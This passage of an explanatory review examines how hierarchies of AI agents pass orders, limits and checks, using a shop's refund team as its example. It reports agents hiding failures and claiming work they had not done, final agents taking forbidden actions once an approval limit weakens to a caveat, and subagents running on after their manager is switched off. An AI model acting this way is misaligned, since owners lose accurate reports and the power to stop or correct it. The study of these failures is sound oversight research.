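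The assumption that every step loses the same share of information fits badly for agents that only pass a message on. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs containing twelve facts through six agents in a row. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to reissue it in full. With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format tested. The worst format lost 2.7% at the first step and almost nothing afterwards. If every step had lost 2.7%, only 85% would have survived.

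A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. Messages in JSON, a standard data format with labelled fields, lost 20% of the facts at the first step and only about 5 percentage points more over the next five steps.

The losses at different levels may also be related. If every level runs the same model, the second agent may keep whatever the first one kept, because both treat the same details as important. A long chain would then lose less than Williamson's formula predicts, but later agents would also be unlikely to notice what is missing. Zeng changed one name halfway along the weaker model's chains, and the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of cases.

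Manager agents usually select, summarise and divide the work rather than just repeat a message, and the losses can then be far larger. Zeng cites an experiment by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) found losses after a single handoff. In 29 of 292 attempts to build a software agent, the orchestrator had a necessary detail but never passed it to the subagents doing the work. In compliance-review tasks, the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. Harder builds may have been more prone to both lost details and low scores, so the lost details may not explain the whole gap.

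The kind of content being delegated also matters. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), a user repeatedly delegated work on a document to a model. After 20 interactions, leading models had degraded the documents by an average of 25%, but 17 of the 19 models tested handled Python code without loss. This experiment had no chain of command, so it shows only that repeated delegation damages some kinds of content more than others.

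### Limits that turn into remarks

Williamson's formula treats intent as a single quantity that shrinks. With language models, the goal often survives while the limits on it weaken. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, for example, supervisors passed on a task but dropped the need for approval. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens. In one example, a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before it goes to an outsider. The handoff still mentions the approval, but only as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document.

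In simulated handoffs through several stages of compression, such limits stopped being binding in 97.2% of cases, and the final agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Neither happened when the handoff carried the original limit forward directly. The experiment does not isolate the effect of depth, because the wording and format of the handoffs changed along with the number of stages. A policy also let the final agents proceed if the handoff contained only a caveat, which made forbidden actions more likely once a limit had weakened.

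A comparison by Li and Wang supports the same conclusion. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) reports that facts about company policy never weakened when a single agent did the work, but 85% of them weakened when an orchestrator directed subagents.

For the shop, a formula based on the average share of facts kept would be misleading, because a message that keeps eleven facts out of twelve, or 92%, may still omit the owner's $100 limit. Checking credentials may not catch the omission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an action at the end of a chain can carry valid credentials and still have little connection with what the user originally authorised.

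The remedy is to send the limit down the chain instead of relying on each manager to restate it. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and added back the full description, which included a label saying "stop", the missing condition, who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. It fell only to 7.0% without the label, but still fell to zero when any one of the other three parts was left out. The owner could therefore attach a line such as "Stop: refunds above $100 need the owner's approval" to every message, however many managers it passes through.

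### How deep developers let chains go

Developers can also limit the depth directly. Anthropic announced a limit of five levels for Claude Code in June 2026. If each level passed on 90% of what it received, the bottom level would receive Williamson's 59%, though the experiments suggest the real figure depends heavily on the model and on what the agents have to do with the message.

There is little evidence that teams need even this much depth. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) tested a system with a default depth of one level and found that allowing two or three levels did not consistently improve its results on two sets of tasks. Agents left to organise themselves also form shallow structures. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), the average depth rose only from 1.22 for the simplest tasks to 1.56 for the hardest. However, the paper measured which agents depended on each other's work,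 not which gave orders.

A limit on depth does not limit the size of the team. If a main agent creates three subagents, each of these creates three more, and this continues for five levels, the main agent has 363 agents below it. An owner who wants to keep track of them all needs a separate limit on how many subagents each agent can create.

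## When a manager's authority improves a team's work

A manager agent's orders can reach the workers intact without improving their work. Suppose the kitchenware shop's manager reads every reply the refund agent drafts to a customer and can reject it and require a revision. This power is called loop-back authority. Each revision uses tokens and time, so the owner needs to know whether customers get better replies as a result.

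### Two predictions

Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023), in *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, used computer models of learning agents to study how influence within a group affects its search for a good solution. As Agachan and colleagues summarise the theory, the effect depends on how similar the agents' beliefs become and how decisive they are. In a flat group, all members influence each other and their beliefs drift towards a vague average. A leader with stable beliefs makes the group both united and decisive, but may also lead to entrapment, where the group settles on a mediocre answer so quickly that it stops looking for a better one.

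For example, three agents might have to choose between refunding broken kettles and replacing them. If all three end up 55% confident in refunds, they agree but barely favor refunds over replacements. If a leader is 95% confident in refunds and the others follow, the shop has a clear policy. But if replacements would please customers more, the shop may never find out, because no agent has a reason to try them.

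The agents in this theory change their beliefs when a leader influences them, but language models may change only their wording. They tend to give in to authoritative corrections, whether or not the corrections are right, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Liang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models under repeated criticism also stop considering alternatives and retreat to safe phrasing.

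The theory of organisations implies that orders to revise should make a text clearer, whereas the work on language models implies that they should make it less clear. Both suggest that a team will produce deeper analysis if no manager forces it to converge.

### Laptop reports with and without loop-back authority

Agachan and colleagues tested these predictions in 2026 by having AI agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops sold on Amazon. Each report had to explain customers' complaints and recommend improvements, using the product's specifications and at least five reviews. A researcher agent gathered the facts, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer produced the report and a critic checked it. A manager agent directed the work from one to the next.

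Two versions of the team reported on each laptop. In the flat version, the manager could comment on the work but not reject it. In the managed version, the manager could return work up to twice per report, with instructions on what to fix. The researchers randomly assigned five models to the roles, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the same assignment for both versions. The five models then graded every report from 1 to 5.

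| Average per report | Flat team | Managed team |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Clarity (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat team's reports scored higher on usefulness and clarity, each by an average of less than a tenth of a point. These differences are moderate relative to how much they varied from laptop to laptop. Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, is 0.42 for usefulness and 0.34 for clarity.

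The managed team used 51.5% more tokens, and its reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The judges marked these reports down mainly for padding, although they were not longer than the others. They also found less strategic depth, meaning that the reports did less to connect a laptop's faults to business consequences such as returns or a damaged reputation.

The harm arose during revision. The managed team's first drafts did not differ measurably from the flat team's reports in hedging, vocabulary or length. In the 31 runs where the writer revised its report, the second draft had about two more hedging words per 1,000 than the first. The typical revision kept 88% of the text, so the writer mostly kept its analysis but hedged it more. This fits sycophancy better than a general decline in the model's reasoning.

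Each order to revise was also associated with a drop of 0.14 points in clarity. That figure is weaker evidence, because the manager may have chosen to send back the worst work. In the 11 runs where the manager never used its authority, the reports scored slightly higher than the flat team's, but with so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

Removing the authority link also removed all revision, though Agachan and colleagues describe that link as the only difference between the two teams. The flat team's run ended when the critic finished, so its writer never acted on the criticism. The experiment therefore compares revising under orders with not revising at all. The flat team's writer might have softened its text just as much if it had revised voluntarily. The manager with authority also reviewed all the team's work after every step, while the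 other manager reviewed only the latest piece.

The judges agreed poorly about the grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored between 0.08 and 0.17 for clarity and between 0.22 and 0.30 for usefulness. Much of the disagreement came from GPT-5.4 grading more harshly than the others. All five judges still preferred the flat team on usefulness, and that result holds whichever judge is left out. The clarity result becomes statistically insignificant if any one of three particular judges is left out.

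Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. Leaving out one tie, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, close to the half expected by chance. One preferred it in 14 of 20 choices and the other in 7 of 19.

The hedging may even have been justified. If two of five reviewers complain about noise, it is more honest to write "the fan may be faulty" than "the fan is faulty". The researchers did not check whether the reports' analysis was true, so the more cautious reports could have been more accurate.

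Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and harms it when the manager can only offer an opinion. Their experiment did not test the first half of this claim. Only the list of specifications in each report had a definite right answer, and in 85 of the 86 reports every specification passed a strict check, so the manager had almost nothing to fix there.

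### When sending work back pays

A simple calculation explains why verification could matter. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are faulty. The manager rejects a faulty draft with probability *h* and a good one with probability *f*. The worker acts on a share *a* of rejections. When it does, it repairs a faulty draft with probability *r* and spoils a good one with probability *s*. The share of good drafts then changes by:

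*a* × [*p* × *h* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *s*]

The bracketed term is the repairs minus the damage. Authority affects only *a*, by making the worker more likely to act on a rejection. Authority therefore multiplies the effect of the manager's judgement, whether good or bad. If the bracketed term is negative, the owner is better off with a worker that ignores its manager.

Suppose the refund agent writes 100 replies and always obeys (*a* = 1). A revision repairs 80% of faulty replies and spoils 20% of good ones. One manager uses software that compares each promise with the shop's refund policy, and rejects 90% of faulty replies and 1% of good ones. Another manager relies on its general impression, and rejects 60% of faulty replies and 50% of good ones.

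| Manager | Faulty replies at first | Replies sent back | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in good replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the policy check | 20 | 19 | 14.4 | 0.2 | +14.2 |
| Relies on its impression | 20 | 52 | 9.6 | 8.0 | +1.6 |
| Uses the policy check | 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | +1.2 |
| Relies on its impression | 2 | 50 | 1.0 | 9.8 | −8.8 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more widely. A check helps partly by finding more faults and partly by leaving good work alone. When faults are rare, even an excellent check improves the work little, as with the laptop specifications. If a model softens its text every time it receives an order, *s* is high and needless rejections do a lot of harm.

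### Studies that disagree

Other comparisons of flat and managed teams have reached opposite results, partly because "flat" means something different in each. The flat team that wrote about laptops passed its work from one agent to the next in a single pass. In *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the flat team was seven agents with company titles who discussed each question as equals for up to three rounds. The managed version divided the agents into layers. Three executives planned the work and chose who would do it, a drafter answered with help from a reviewer and sometimes a specialist, and another agent put the answer into its final form.

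Wang and colleagues used three tests. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs, MuSR's are about long stories such as murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0's are about a passage that sometimes doesn't contain the answer. Each cell gives the flat team's score, then the layered team's.

| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
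| MuSR | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |

The layered team won seven of the nine comparisons and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine. In the laptop experiment, management increased token use. Both results can be true because a discussion among seven agents uses many tokens and a single pass along a line uses few.

Some of the gain on SQuAD 2.0 came from layered teams declining more often to answer questions that had no answer in the passage. Flat teams declined at most 3% of these questions, while layered teams declined 14% to 40%, depending on the model and settings. If half the questions had no answer, this alone would explain about 18 of the 32 points GPT-OSS-120B gained.

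The phrasing of answers may explain more. MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 score an answer by its word overlap with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Paris", the reply "It was in Paris" scores only 0.4. A final agent that trims the answer can therefore raise the score without improving the reasoning. Wang and colleagues changed the planning, the number of participants and the final step together, so their results cannot be credited to authority.

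*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found that teams of agents without a leader scored higher than teams with one in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. The exception was Mistral on a test of recognising veiled hate speech. The study used four small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tests of common sense and two of social understanding. In the flat teams, three to seven agents debated and then voted. In the hierarchical teams, a leader gave each agent instructions, sometimes through two managers, and made the final decision, even against the majority.

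The size of the lead is unclear. Muralidharan and colleagues report an average of 5.3 points, but the scores they list imply 8.2. On the Social IQa test, the listed scores put flat teams 7 to 14 points ahead with every model, while the statistical analysis gives an average lead of less than 1 point. In that analysis, the difference is significant only on the two common-sense tests.

Voting could account for much of the flat teams' success. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. With seven agents, that rises to 87%. If a leader that is right 70% of the time always overrules the others, the team is right only 70% of the time. As with monitors, the benefit of voting is smaller when all the agents run the same model, but no agent has to be a good judge of the others.

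### Dividing the work

The largest of these comparisons, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), held more things constant by giving every design the same tools, task instructions and computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of design, model and task. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, all old by late 2026. In the centralised design, an orchestrator divided the task among workers and combined their results. In the decentralised design, the workers debated as equals until they agreed. The table gives average success rates.

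| Task | One agent | Equals | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Searching the web | 31.8 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34.4 | Not reported | 27.8 |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 33.2 | 28.2 |

On financial analysis, the orchestrator's team did 80.8% better than one agent. The task divides naturally, since one worker can read the news while another reads the company's official filings and a third studies its operations. In Minecraft, the orchestrator's team did 50.3% worse than one agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. The orchestrator split this into researching the recipe, checking the stock and making the object, although every agent could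 already see the stock. The budget was fixed, so the messages between agents left less of it for the work.

These figures also give a rough estimate of what command adds to teamwork. On financial analysis, a team of equals gained 26.0 points over one agent, and the orchestrator's team gained 28.2. By this estimate, command accounts for about 2 of the 28 points, and dividing the work or comparing results accounts for most of the rest. On the other four tasks with figures for both teams, the orchestrator's team was 1.2 points ahead on one and 2.8 to 5.0 points behind on the other three. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because an orchestrator also divides the work differently from a group of debaters.

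Kim and colleagues also estimated, from the tokens in each run's log, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They report that errors multiplied 17.2 times among agents working separately but only 4.4 times under an orchestrator, which checks results before combining them. Because these figures do not count wrong answers, they are weaker evidence for a manager's checks than they seem. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the multiplication of errors had no significant relation to success.

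They found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This agrees with the calculation for the shop, where rejection helps little when faults are rare. The rule has exceptions. On the office tasks, teams of equals did slightly better than a single agent, which already succeeded 63% of the time.

### More computing, more checking or more authority?

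A team normally uses more computing than one agent, so gains from extra computing can be mistaken for gains from organisation. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) separates these two effects. The agents in these teams learned from earlier problems how to assign roles, when to speak and what to share. On five tests of mathematics and physics, the teams averaged 66.7% and their strongest member 48.8%. Given as much computing as the whole team, that member reached 58.7%. More computing therefore accounts for 9.9 of the 17.9 points gained, and working as a team for the other 8.0.

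In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a field called Agent Management Science, which would apply research on human organisations to agents. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol 23 very hard problems from ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 18 (78%).

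Ordinary teams tend to fix on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin". To counter this, their phased organisation first explores alternatives, and a team then checks each promising answer. An idea basin resembles entrapment, except that agents can fall into one without a leader, so removing the manager does not guarantee that a team will avoid settling too early.

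The rise from 35% to 78% can't be attributed to authority, because other things changed with each step. The agents also exchanged ideas, searched more widely and checked answers more thoroughly. ProgramLab, another of the group's tests, kept the same ten agents and changed only whether they worked as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task. The choice made a difference of up to 13 points, but it concerns how to group agents rather than how much power to give a manager.

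### Does command pay where checking is cheap?

The condition that Agachan and colleagues propose concerns what the manager can verify while the team is working. Researchers can mark a common-sense question instantly because they have an answer key. The leader in the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues had no key, so the answers were not easy for it to check. It had to judge them with the same small model that the other agents had used to produce them.

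Checking takes the least effort in formal mathematics, where a program can accept or reject a proof written in the Lean language without any judgement. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) describes a coordinator that directs a group of agents writing Lean proofs. A rejection shows that a proof has failed but not what to do next, since the worker may need a hint, the statement may be false, or the whole plan may be wrong. Each worker therefore reports why it failed, and the coordinator then helps the worker, corrects the statement, or withdraws that part of the plan and starts it again.

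With Claude Opus 5, Zhou's system Maestro proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems, while the same model in its usual coding agent proved 19. Maestro also did better than every earlier proof system on the tests they shared. Those systems kept dividing a difficult step into smaller ones without reconsidering the plan above it, so the power to revise the plan plausibly explains the gain. But Maestro differs from the other systems in several ways, and these results do not isolate the effect of that power.

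When work is easy to check, agents can also achieve a lot without a manager. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an advanced agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest problems. Better organisation saved money on those problems but did not lead to any more solutions.

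Agents can even make discoveries together with no agent in charge. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, where agents running different models choose their own research directions and build a shared literature. The agents obtained new results on five problems. One was an arrangement of 604 equal spheres in eleven dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. A program can check it by calculating the distance between the spheres in each of the 182,106 pairs. Any agent could therefore check another's result, so none needed the authority to declare it sound.

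Zou comes closest to measuring the effect of checking. Across eight tests, teams improved most on their strongest member when agents could recognise correct reasoning once it appeared. The rank correlation between this ability and the improvement was 0.90, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. The finding supports checking as a condition for good teamwork, though eight tests is a small number. It provides no evidence about command because the teams organised themselves.

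The next table compares the proposed condition with the results for managed teams. How much effort a check takes the manager is partly a matter of judgement.

| Work | Could the manager check it cheaply? | Result with a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis in laptop reports | No | Slightly worse |
| Specifications in laptop reports | Yes | No change, as almost nothing was wrong |
| Questions about a supplied text (MuSiQue, SQuAD 2.0) | Partly, by rereading the text | Better |
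| Questions about long stories (MuSR) | With difficulty | Better with one model, worse with two |
| Common-sense questions | No | Worse |
| Questions about social situations and veiled hate speech | No | Mostly worse, but not significantly |
| Financial analysis | Partly, against the documents | Far better than one agent, about equal to a team of equals |
| Office tasks and web searches | Partly, by looking at the records or pages | About equal to one agent |
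| Software repair and command-line tasks | Often, by running the program | Slightly worse and clearly worse than one agent |
| Making objects in Minecraft | Yes, by looking at the stock | Far worse than one agent |
| Proofs in Lean | Yes | Better than one agent |

Many of the rows fit the condition, but the results on software, command-line work and Minecraft do not. A manager can often test a program by running it, and can see whether an object is in the stock, yet the orchestrator's teams did worse than a single agent on all three. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so chance may explain some of the gap there. A more likely explanation is that a manager helps only when the work divides into parts as well as being easy to check, and when first attempts fail often enough to leave room for improvement.

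Being able to check work easily also helps single agents and teams of equals, so a managed team's success under this condition doesn't show that the manager's authority helped. The condition is true only if easy checking makes authority more useful. The shop owner could test this by running four versions of the refund team, all of which let the refund agent revise its replies.

| | Manager may only comment | Manager may order a revision |
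|---|---|---|
| Manager relies on its impression | A | B |
| Manager has the policy check | C | D |

The difference B − A is the effect of authority without a check, and D − C is the effect with a check. If the condition is right, D − C should be positive and larger than B − A. The laptop experiment measured something like B − A, except that its flat team never revised. Zhou compared something like D with a single agent. None of these studies compared all four versions.

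The result may also depend on the model. If the refund agent already treats every comment as an order, A and B will be almost the same, and so will C and D. The owner would then have to control when the manager speaks, because withdrawing its authority would change little.

Designers may soon stop making such choices by hand. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches management, writes that he had expected people would have to design agents' organisations carefully, but now thinks AI can learn to organise work by itself. Zou's teams, for example, learned their strategies from as few as 15 mathematics problems and applied them unchanged to new tests. An owner who leaves the structure to the agents still has to decide whether any of them may overrule another.

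For now, the owner could follow the rule Agachan and colleagues recommend and require a revision only when a reply fails a check, not when the manager simply dislikes it. The manager could send back a reply that promises something outside the refund policy or leaves out the amount. If it merely thought the tone could be warmer, it would have to let the reply go out.

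## Oversight, responsibility and failure at the top

If the refund team pays a customer twice, the shop's owner loses the money. The owner can lower an agent's score or switch it off, but, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can hold an AI system accountable the way they could an employee. A person still has to answer for what the team does, and a chain of command should make that easier.

### What the owner needs from the chain

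An order from the owner has to reach every agent it concerns, including those in the middle of a task. Reid and colleagues describe a buying agent that negotiates with suppliers for several days. It starts with a spending limit of $20,000, but partway through, its owner notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The owner could prevent this by having the payment software look up the current limit before each purchase.

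The owner must also be able to trace each action to the order behind it. This requires a log of the agents' actions and messages, with a separate identity for each running copy. If all twenty copies of the refund agent share one login, the log records that "the refund agent" made a payment, but not which copy made it or on whose instructions. According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires a log of the whole chain.

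Even a complete log may not identify a single culprit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 95 failed runs. The original fault typically passed through five recorded steps before it became visible, and in 26 runs a second, unrelated fault also contributed. Reid and colleagues add that sometimes only the group as a whole causes the harm, through many actions that are each reasonable.

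Someone first has to notice the failure. *OrchestraBench* (2026) warns that a task sent to the wrong agent still produces a plausible answer. Workers may also hide what went wrong. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), researchers put obstacles in agents' way, and some agents, without being asked to lie, concealed their failures or claimed to have done things they had not. The superior in these tests was a human user, but a manager agent that relies on its workers' reports faces the same risk.

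Detecting a problem helps only if it leads to action. Magentic-One, one of the systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, has an orchestrator that keeps a ledger and flags when the agents are stuck in a loop. It detected trouble in 41% of its failed runs, but the warnings did not lead to effective responses. Human reviewers, by contrast, get tired and start approving everything. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting known mistakes among the requests. If the owner approves four out of ten planted bad refunds, they are probably approving a similar share of real bad refunds.

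Switching off the manager may not stop the team, because the subagents it created may keep running with no agent in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that a manager pass the shutdown on to its subagents. They also recommend time limits, which are a useful backup if the manager has crashed and cannot pass the shutdown on, because an agent with a time limit shuts down by itself.

### Who is responsible for a double refund

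Suppose the manager tells copy A of the refund agent to refund $60 for the cracked kettle. Copy A pays but does not report back. Ten minutes later, the manager gives the job to copy B, which cannot see the payment record and pays again. The reviewer responsible for monitoring payments does not check them until the evening.

*Organizational Structure and Responsibility* (Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, 2006) distinguishes several kinds of responsibility using the logic of power, coordination and control links.

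| Kind of responsibility | Which agent has it | In the double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The agent whose action brings about the harm | Copy B |
| Task-based | The agent whose role has the task in the original plan | The manager |
| Social | The agent with the task, once the task has gone wrong | The manager |
| Coordinational | The agent that has to pass on information another needs for its task | Copy A |
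| Failure-based | The agent with a control link, which has to monitor and step in | The reviewer |

The table assumes that the original plan assigned refunds to the manager, and that a coordination link runs from the refund agent to the manager. Copy B was obliged to pay because the manager had authority over it, but under these definitions an order does not transfer the task itself.

The definition of causal responsibility is:

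R<sup>c</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(Dτ) = [*i*: α] Dτ ∧ DO(*i*: α) ∧ ¬Dτ

Here τ is the goal, that the customer receives $60 exactly once. Dτ means that the goal has become impossible or less likely, and DO(*i*: α) means that agent *i* is about to perform action α. An agent is causally responsible if it performs an action when nothing is wrong yet and that action is bound to do the damage. Copy A's payment met the goal, so the cause is copy B's payment.

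However, the manager also falls under the definition because of the words "or less likely". Its second order made a correct result less likely as soon as the manager sent it, before copy B had paid anything. Copy A's silence also made a correct result less likely, and Royakkers and colleagues accept that failing to inform another agent can be a cause. An owner who wants to use the definition has to decide whether the harm begins with the second payment or with the risk of it.

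Blame also requires knowledge. Royakkers and colleagues give the example of an editorial board whose chair forgets to tell a member to review some papers within a week. The member causes the delay but does not deserve the blame. Copy B is in the same position, since it could not have known about the first payment.

The manager's case is less clear. Royakkers and colleagues write that an agent is blameworthy if it knew, or could have known, what its action would lead to, but their formula includes only what the agent knew. Under the formula, a manager that never looks at the payment record can never deserve blame for a double payment. Their written definition is the better guide for the shop, because the manager could have checked the record before it repeated the order.

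Once the reviewer discovers the failure, its control link obliges it to recover the extra $60. (Appointing another agent to watch the reviewer would only move the problem up a level.)

The repair differs for each kind of responsibility. The owner could require copy A to report every payment, give copy B access to the payment record, or make the manager check before it repeats an order. The surest repair would be to have the payment software reject a second refund for the same purchase, without involving any of the agents.

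### What a manager keeps when it delegates

Norman and Reed, in *A Logic of Delegation*, also hold that delegation leaves responsibility with the agent that delegates. They write S<sub>*x*</sub> A to mean that agent *x* is responsible for bringing about a situation A. Two of their rules are:

S<sub>*x*</sub> S<sub>*y*</sub> A → S<sub>*y*</sub> A

S<sub>*x*</sub> S<sub>*y*</sub> A → S<sub>*x*</sub> A

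If *x* is responsible for *y* being responsible for A, then both are responsible for A. This rule comes from an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another has acted himself.

The rules also work along a chain. Suppose manager *m* acts through deputy *d*, which acts through refund agent *r*. Applying the second rule twice gives:

S<sub>*m*</sub> S<sub>*d*</sub> S<sub>*r*</sub> A → S<sub>*m*</sub> S<sub>*r*</sub> A → S<sub>*m*</sub> A

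The manager is therefore as responsible as if it had dealt with the refund agent directly. A longer chain doesn't reduce its responsibility, although it may make the log harder to follow.

Responsibility is harder to assign when delegation plays out over time. Norman and Reed imagine a consultant who releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, after which the patient goes home and murders his family. A weaker rule holds the consultant responsible for making the murder possible, while a stronger one extends that responsibility to the murder itself. Norman and Reed argue that the stronger rule is unreasonable for many social systems and that legal systems do not generally accept it. Under the weaker rule, guilt still depends on other factors, such as whether the consultant could have foreseen what happened.

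In the shop, the manager might give a new copy of the refund agent access to the payment system, and an impostor might later persuade that copy to send $90. Under the weaker rule, the manager is responsible for making the payment possible. How serious that is depends on what the manager knew. Giving the copy access was careless if the owner had warned the manager about impostors or the copy had failed earlier tests.

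Norman and Reed also distinguish forbearance, which is being responsible for not doing something oneself, from interdiction, which is being responsible for making sure nobody does it. If the owner's rule about refunds above $100 requires only forbearance from the manager, the manager can comply and still let the refund agent pay $150. OpenAI's rule against delegating a forbidden task is meant to close this gap, and writing the owner's rule as an interdiction would also close it.

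Orders to a group need similar care. "All of you stand up!" requires everyone to act, while "Someone shut the door!" requires only one person to. Norman and Reed's "Flip the switch!" is more awkward, because if two people obey, the switch ends up where it started. "Refund the kettle" is the same kind of order. If the manager sends it to all twenty copies of the refund agent, the customer could receive $1,200, or nothing if every copy leaves the job to another, so the manager should name one copy.

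### Managers that the workers cannot see

A worker may not know it has a manager. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) compared groups of five agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no manager. All the agents in the main experiment ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. A visible leader summarised the discussion under its own name. A hidden orchestrator's summary reached the workers as a notice that "Team policy has been updated", and their instructions said they were all equals.

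Half of the groups had only a short description of their roles. The others also had a long list of ethical principles and an instruction to check every answer against it. In the main task, the groups lived in a house where an automated system made increasingly abusive demands over 15 turns, ending with an order to choose a member to put out in the freezing cold. Agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write privately.

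Fukui measured what the paper calls dissociation. The score rises with an agent's share of private actions and its use of protective words, and falls with its use of sexual words. With the ethical principles in place, groups under a hidden orchestrator scored nearly one standard deviation higher than groups under a visible leader (Hedges' *g* = 0.975, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). Groups with a visible leader did not differ significantly from groups with no manager. The next table gives averages for the groups with the ethical principles.

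| Group | Private share of manager's actions | Private share of workers' actions | Manager's public words | Words per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% | 1,433 | 1,238 |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 11.2% | 981 | 1,143 |
| No manager | – | 6.1% | – | 1,336 |

Fukui concludes that concealed power makes the orchestrator withdraw into itself. A simpler explanation is that the orchestrator followed its instructions, which said that its statements were "not directly visible to members". An agent told this has little reason to speak publicly. Groups with a hidden orchestrator produced more private writing than groups with a visible leader, and if all five agents act equally often, the orchestrator alone accounts for about half of the difference.

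The workers in groups with a manager had the same instructions as those in groups without one, yet they wrote privately almost twice as often. But they also received unexplained policy notices in a house where an automated system was already threatening them. The notices may have had this effect whether or not an agent sent them. Testing more groups with the same notices from ordinary software would help to settle this.

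The score is hard to interpret. It counts protective words as a sign of dissociation, but the paper also treats a loss of protective language as one of the harms of hidden orchestration. Fukui acknowledges that no human readers systematically checked whether the word counts measure what they are supposed to.

The ethical principles had no significant effect on the dissociation score. But they reduced the signs of deliberation in the agents' private reflections by about one standard deviation, and the agents' recognition of each other as individuals by somewhat more. Both reductions occurred under all three structures.

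In a second task, groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. All 125 groups found at least one error, and they missed very few overall. Fukui takes this as evidence that tests of output overlook internal damage, but the result is equally consistent with the groups having no damage that matters to the work. The task was too easy to distinguish between these explanations, and it was not the task that produced the dissociation scores.

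The experiment is therefore weak evidence that concealed power harms a team, but there are other reasons to avoid concealing power. A worker that receives an unsigned notice cannot tell whether it came from someone with authority over the worker or from an impostor. As with anonymous punishment, the worker also cannot ask the sender for a reason.

### When the manager is wrong

A manager's mistake can spread further than a worker's. Suppose 200 customers complain after the shop's 30-day limit, and each copy of the refund agent handles ten of them. If one copy misreads the limit as 90 days, the shop wrongly pays up to ten customers. If the manager misreads it and tells every copy that the limit is 90 days, the shop may wrongly pay all 200.

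The workers are badly placed to catch such a mistake because, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out, they generally cannot see the whole task. A lead agent can also erase its workers' correct findings by summarizing them inaccurately, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes. The same source adds that a manager can keep errors from spreading if it compares its workers' answers with independent evidence instead of sending them all the same false premise. In the mathematical model in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), how far an error spreads depends on where it enters and which agent's output becomes the final answer, as well as on which agents communicate.

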